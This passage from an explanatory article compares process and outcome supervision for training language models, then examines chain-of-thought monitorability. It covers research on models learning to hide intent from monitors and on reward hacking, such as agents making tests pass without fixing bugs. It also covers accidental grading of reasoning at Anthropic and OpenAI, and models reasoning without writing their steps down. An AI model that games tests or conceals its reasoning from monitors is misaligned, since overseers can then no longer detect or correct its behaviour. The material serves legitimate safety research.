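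Jia and colleagues extend this argument to H steps. At any state that appears often in the data, what happens before is independent of what happens after. If the error before the state varied a lot between attempts, the total error would vary too, and the fitted function would not match the data. So the errors before and after such a state must be nearly constant and cancel. Rarely visited states can break this pattern, but a new policy reaches them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the old one.

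This reasoning applies only if different attempts can pass through the same state. In ordinary text generation, the state is everything written so far, so attempts that begin differently never reach the same state. In their discussion of training on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single tokens then amounts to coverage of complete attempts. In the example with 20 choices, the coverage number would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem would still hold, but its guarantee would be too weak to help. Standard guarantees for process supervision depend on the same number, so step labels don't remove this problem.

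### The cost of seeing only the total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that outcome supervision needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts when the goal is the sum of the step rewards and coverage is good. Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The known lower limit for process supervision is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Replacing step rewards with totals therefore adds a factor of $H$, so a ten-step task needs about ten times as many attempts.

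But each attempt under process supervision has H labels, so the total number of labels is of the same order under process and outcome supervision. Since checking an answer usually costs far less than labeling a step, outcome supervision may be cheaper in this setting even though it needs more attempts. The comparison changes if attempts are expensive, as they are for agents that work for hours.

Outcome supervision can be much worse than process supervision when the outcome reward isn't a sum of step rewards. One example is a task that succeeds only if every step is right, like a combination lock with two choices per digit. Ren and Xie prove that reducing the shortfall below 1/8 can take at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts, which is 256 for 10 steps and about 262,000 for 20. With a label on every step, one attempt would be enough to learn the whole combination. The data in their proof cover single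 steps well, but outcome supervision still needs this many attempts because nearly all of them fail, and a failure gives almost no information about the combination.

Many mathematics problems are closer to this lock than to a sum, because one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. But language models don't start by guessing at random. A policy that already solves a problem some of the time gets useful feedback from outcomes, though one that always fails is in much the same position as the learner in the proof.

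*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies how many labeled examples a verifier needs to learn to check chains of n steps. If the steps aren't redundant, process supervision reduces that number by a factor on the order of n/ln n. For 20 steps, n/ln n is about 6.7, and an experiment measured the same advantage. If every step in each example has its own label, process supervision still requires about three times as many labels as outcome supervision, despite using 6.7 times fewer examples.

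### Exploration, computation and faulty reasoning

The offline theorem does not show how to obtain data with good coverage. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that makes its own attempts. If some single dataset could cover every policy the learner might consider, outcome rewards are again nearly as good as step rewards, though the bound is about H times worse than for a comparable method with step rewards.

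In some constructed tasks with only two steps, the difference is exponential. The reward in these tasks depends on $d$ unknown numbers. A learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts if it sees the reward for each step, but a number that grows exponentially with $d$ if it sees only the total reward. Even a short task can therefore be very hard to learn from outcomes if its rewards are complicated enough.

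The theorems cover the number of attempts, not the GPU time needed to generate them or to find the best-fitting reward function. Chen and colleagues note that their general algorithm includes an optimization step that is computationally inefficient, although they give a simpler version for tasks where each action, such as adding a token to a text, has a predictable result. GRPO and PPO work differently from these algorithms, so the theorems don't predict how quickly either would learn from outcomes.

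The theorem also assumes that both kinds of feedback measure the same goal, so the step rewards must add up to the outcome reward. Correctness labels generally don't. Under the outcome reward, a policy that always uses the faulty pens subtraction at this price is already optimal. If the goal were instead the number of correct steps, outcome supervision in the theorem's sense would have to provide that number, one out of three, which an answer checker can't determine from the final answer. Jia and colleagues' result therefore gives no reason to expect training on final answers to produce sound reasoning.

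### Why an advantage can serve as a step reward

Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards derived from outcomes. Let μ be any policy, such as the prover that Setlur and colleagues used. Its advantage $A^{\mu}(s,a)$ is how much action a changes the average total reward if μ finishes the attempt. A standard identity in reinforcement learning connects these advantages to the performance of another policy π:

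$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the largest total advantage also has the best outcome. Errors in the estimated advantages weaken this guarantee, and their effect grows with the number of steps.

The guarantee holds even for a prover that never succeeds, but its advantages then give no more help than an outcome reward.

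Using the prover's chance of success directly, without subtracting its chance before the step, can favor the wrong policy. Suppose a task has two steps, and the first is a choice between openings A and B. After A, the chance of success is 0.6 whatever the policy does next. After B, one continuation always succeeds and the others always fail, and the prover picks the successful one 10% of the time. The prover chooses each opening half the time, so its chance of success at the start is 0.35.

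| Best route through | True chance of success | Sum of the prover's chances | Sum of its advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Opening B | 1.0 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

Adding up the chances of success favors opening A, even though B allows certain success, while adding up the advantages favors B. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss from using chances can be at least a third of the largest possible reward. Monte Carlo labels estimate these chances, so training that adds up the scores of a PRM built on them risks the same kind of loss. This can happen in a badly matched task, but Wang and colleagues still obtained better results with such scores than with an ORM.

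## How grading steps affects the readability and monitoring of reasoning

Researchers who want people to be able to see what a model is doing disagree about whether rewarding its reasoning makes that easier or harder. Some favor process supervision because they expect it to make AI systems safer, while others avoid rewarding the reasoning because they expect that to make systems less safe.

### The safety case for rewarding reasoning

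Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, make the case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where developers adjust every part to improve a final result, to process-based, where people break the task into parts they understand and supervise each one directly. In one of their examples, a system reviews the literature on whether to take iron supplements. It would clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's population and design, and combine the studies that pass. A person can check any of these parts without knowing whether the supplements eventually helped.

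Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to judge a system's reasoning rather than its outcomes. First, some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, have outcomes that nobody can measure in time, so developers can only judge whether the reasoning is sound. Second, outcome measures capture what people want only imperfectly, and a capable enough system may find it easier to get a high score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task. Judging each part in advance removes that incentive. Uesato and colleagues make the same safety argument for rewarding steps.

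Lightman and colleagues applied this argument to the chain of thought, arguing that process supervision is inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of treating a good outcome as a sign of good behavior. They also claimed that it has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that it improves performance as well as safety. They hoped this would speed adoption, since companies under pressure to release the most capable model may skip safety methods that reduce performance. OpenAI, where they worked, suggested that process supervision might offer "the best of both worlds" if the results held outside mathematics.

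### How far current methods fit that case

Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind systems made of separate parts, each with a role that people understand. But in a chain of thought, one network writes every step, and the boundaries between steps exist only in the text. A person can approve a step without knowing what computation produced it. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since training sets each weight to whatever makes the whole network work.

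The safety case also depends on where the labels come from. The human labels in PRM800K can fairly be said to reward "reasoning that people endorse", but Monte Carlo labels only count right answers and would favor the subtraction in the pens example. Training a policy on scores from a PRM built on Monte Carlo labels is outcome supervision applied to each step, so the safety case doesn't cover it. An LLM judge's labels reflect human endorsement only as far as its standards match people's. Even the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels missed most of the wrong steps in solutions with correct answers.

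Stuhlmüller and Byun also predicted that developers would be drawn back towards training on outcomes. Once developers can measure how well a whole system performs, they can nearly always improve that score by training every part on it, and the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. Something similar happens with PRMs when developers add an answer checker to stop the policy from earning step rewards with empty text. The checker keeps the policy solving problems, but part of the reward no longer depends on how it solves them.

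### What a reward does to the text

A person or a second model can read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, such as a coding agent's plan to make the tests pass without fixing the bug. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Monitorability is how well such a reader can detect what the model is doing. It depends on the text reflecting the model's actual plans, but a reward on the text encourages whatever the grader likes, whether or not it reflects those plans.

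*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that too much training pressure on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", a slightly weaker or more expensive model, in order to leave the reasoning unrewarded and keep it informative. Bowen Baker also co-wrote the earlier "Let's Verify Step by Step", which reported a negative alignment tax for rewarding reasoning steps, meaning that the safer training method also produced the better model.

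The two papers are compatible because they concern different kinds of grading. A PRM for mathematics estimates whether a step is correct, while a misbehavior grader checks for unwelcome thoughts. Suppose a coding agent writes, "The tests only check one function, so I can make it always return true." A correctness grader might accept this, since both halves are accurate, but a misbehavior grader would penalize it. The agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence, and the second may be the smaller change.

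Correctness grading leaves less room for this when a problem is hard, because the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, distinguishes a model's tendency to write a thought down from its need to do so to complete a task. Redwood expects pressure on the chain of thought to affect mainly the tendency. A model can leave out a short plan to cheat more easily than a long calculation.

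But correct steps can still mislead a reader. A policy could work out Ana's bill internally by subtracting groups from pens and then write "4 groups at 2 dollars cost 8 dollars". A perfect PRM would give that line the highest score, and the reader would see a sound method that the policy hadn't used. If the PRM penalizes every wrong step, the policy may also stop writing false starts and doubts, which would be useful to a monitor.

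There is direct evidence that penalizing unwelcome thoughts can make reasoning harder to monitor. The evidence on grading steps for correctness is less direct and more mixed. In Uesato and colleagues' study, process-based training was associated with fewer faulty steps, although much of that benefit probably came from imitating human solutions. Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test suggests that a step reward can change how reasoning reads without changing the mathematics. Neither study measured whether a monitor could still detect misbehavior.

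### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Leaving the chain of thought ungraded requires no step splitter or PRM, but the training code must keep the reasoning out of every grader's input. A grader meant to score only the result may still receive a transcript of the whole attempt. If that transcript includes the chain of thought, training rewards or penalizes the reasoning even though no one decided that it should. In 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that this had happened while they trained models they later released.

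Anthropic reported that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases the code included preference models, which predict the response people would prefer. The error was confined to graphical interface tasks, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets.

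Redwood counts three such incidents at Anthropic. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The exposure for an earlier model, Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid grading the reasoning. Redwood guesses that the technical errors happened because many teams build training tasks in parallel, any team can expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody is responsible for checking all the tasks.

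Redwood suggests two checks that take little work. In the simpler one, a person reads 100 random samples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8% of samples contain a chain of thought, the chance of missing every one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss an error that affects 0.01% of samples 99% of the time. The other check, which can run automatically on many attempts, changes only the chain of thought in a stored attempt and tests whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that finding the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, and Redwood labels its account of what went wrong as speculation.

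The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. Using an automated system it had built to detect grading of the chain of thought, it scanned past runs and found that graders had been given the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

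OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on that measure, but it didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He is still concerned about thoughts that a model rarely writes down. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The grader would then have marked down 15 attempts in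 a million (0.1% of 1.5%), too few to show up in either of OpenAI's measurements. But the training runs are so large that even this little pressure might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. He puts the chance that the model learned to suppress something of this kind at about 3%.

A model trained this way would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out. Developers would lose earlier evidence that the model had the goal, and later models trained on its outputs could also leave the goal out of their reasoning. OpenAI also found in experiments that grading the chain of thought did not change several of its properties. All but one of the experiments used more graded samples than any of the released models had. The reviewer finds them convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but expects that other properties could change with less training.

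These disclosures show that a team using outcome supervision to keep reasoning ungraded also has to check what every grader receives, for every type of task, and keep checking as tasks change. This is harder for a team that uses a PRM on some tasks, because some graders should receive the reasoning and others should not.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Monitoring and step rewards both rely on reasoning appearing in the text. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of how it reasons. But Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview probably isn't reasoning about a topic through a long series of dependent steps if it doesn't legibly discuss that topic. In one test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its accuracy on mathematics problems, so the model wasn't relying on hidden meanings in the wording.

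Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK government's AI Security Institute had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

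A separate test gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly all the test tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

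Both tests measure what the model can do without writing, not how often it reasons silently when it is free to write. They still matter for process supervision because a PRM can score only written steps. If a policy goes straight from the problem to the answer, a step reward is the same as an outcome reward. Developers could require written steps, but then they might be grading an explanation that the model didn't need to reach its answer. The policy could then get a better score from a correctness grader by changing only the text, much as it could with a misbehavior grader.

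Models are also gaining control over what they write. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. None followed the instructions more than 15.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's rate by more than a factor of ten. In AISI's December 2026 tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

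Keeping graders away from the reasoning wouldn't stop it from becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without writing it out. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Rewards on final responses can also change the written reasoning. A coauthor of Redwood's article on Anthropic suspects that this kind of indirect pressure, rather than the accidental grading, is the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

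### Supervised or unsupervised reasoning text

OpenAI and Anthropic now favor leaving the chain of thought largely ungraded, at least as a policy. OpenAI has committed not to directly optimize the reasoning of its frontier models. Anthropic generally doesn't directly reward its models' reasoning for looking a particular way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take a more flexible position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They call monitorability fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations signed the paper, which asks developers to publish monitorability results and weigh them alongside capability. A developer could follow this advice and still grade reasoning if the benefit seemed worth the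 loss of monitorability.

Stuhlmüller and Byun favor process supervision, as Lightman and colleagues did for mathematics. Their case is strongest when no reliable outcome is available, as with long-range forecasts, or when people need the reasoning itself, as with proofs and teaching. If the steps aren't graded in those settings, the reasoning may be honest but wrong.

Developers can sometimes get some of the benefits of grading steps while keeping some of the ability to monitor reasoning. Many models write a chain of thought first and then a separate solution for the user. A PRM or a proof verifier can grade the steps of that solution while the training code withholds the chain of thought from every grader. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar separation for companies that want to show users the reasoning, in which another model writes a presentable summary and the original stays free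 of training pressure. This separation depends on the same kind of code that failed at both companies, and rewards on the solution can still affect the reasoning.

The choice also depends on how informative the reasoning text is when it isn't graded. The Stack quotes GPT-6 Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, who worked at OpenAI at the time, responded that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". If the text becomes less informative even without grading, developers lose less by rewarding its steps. But as long as they have no other way to read a model's intentions, whatever information remains is harder to replace.
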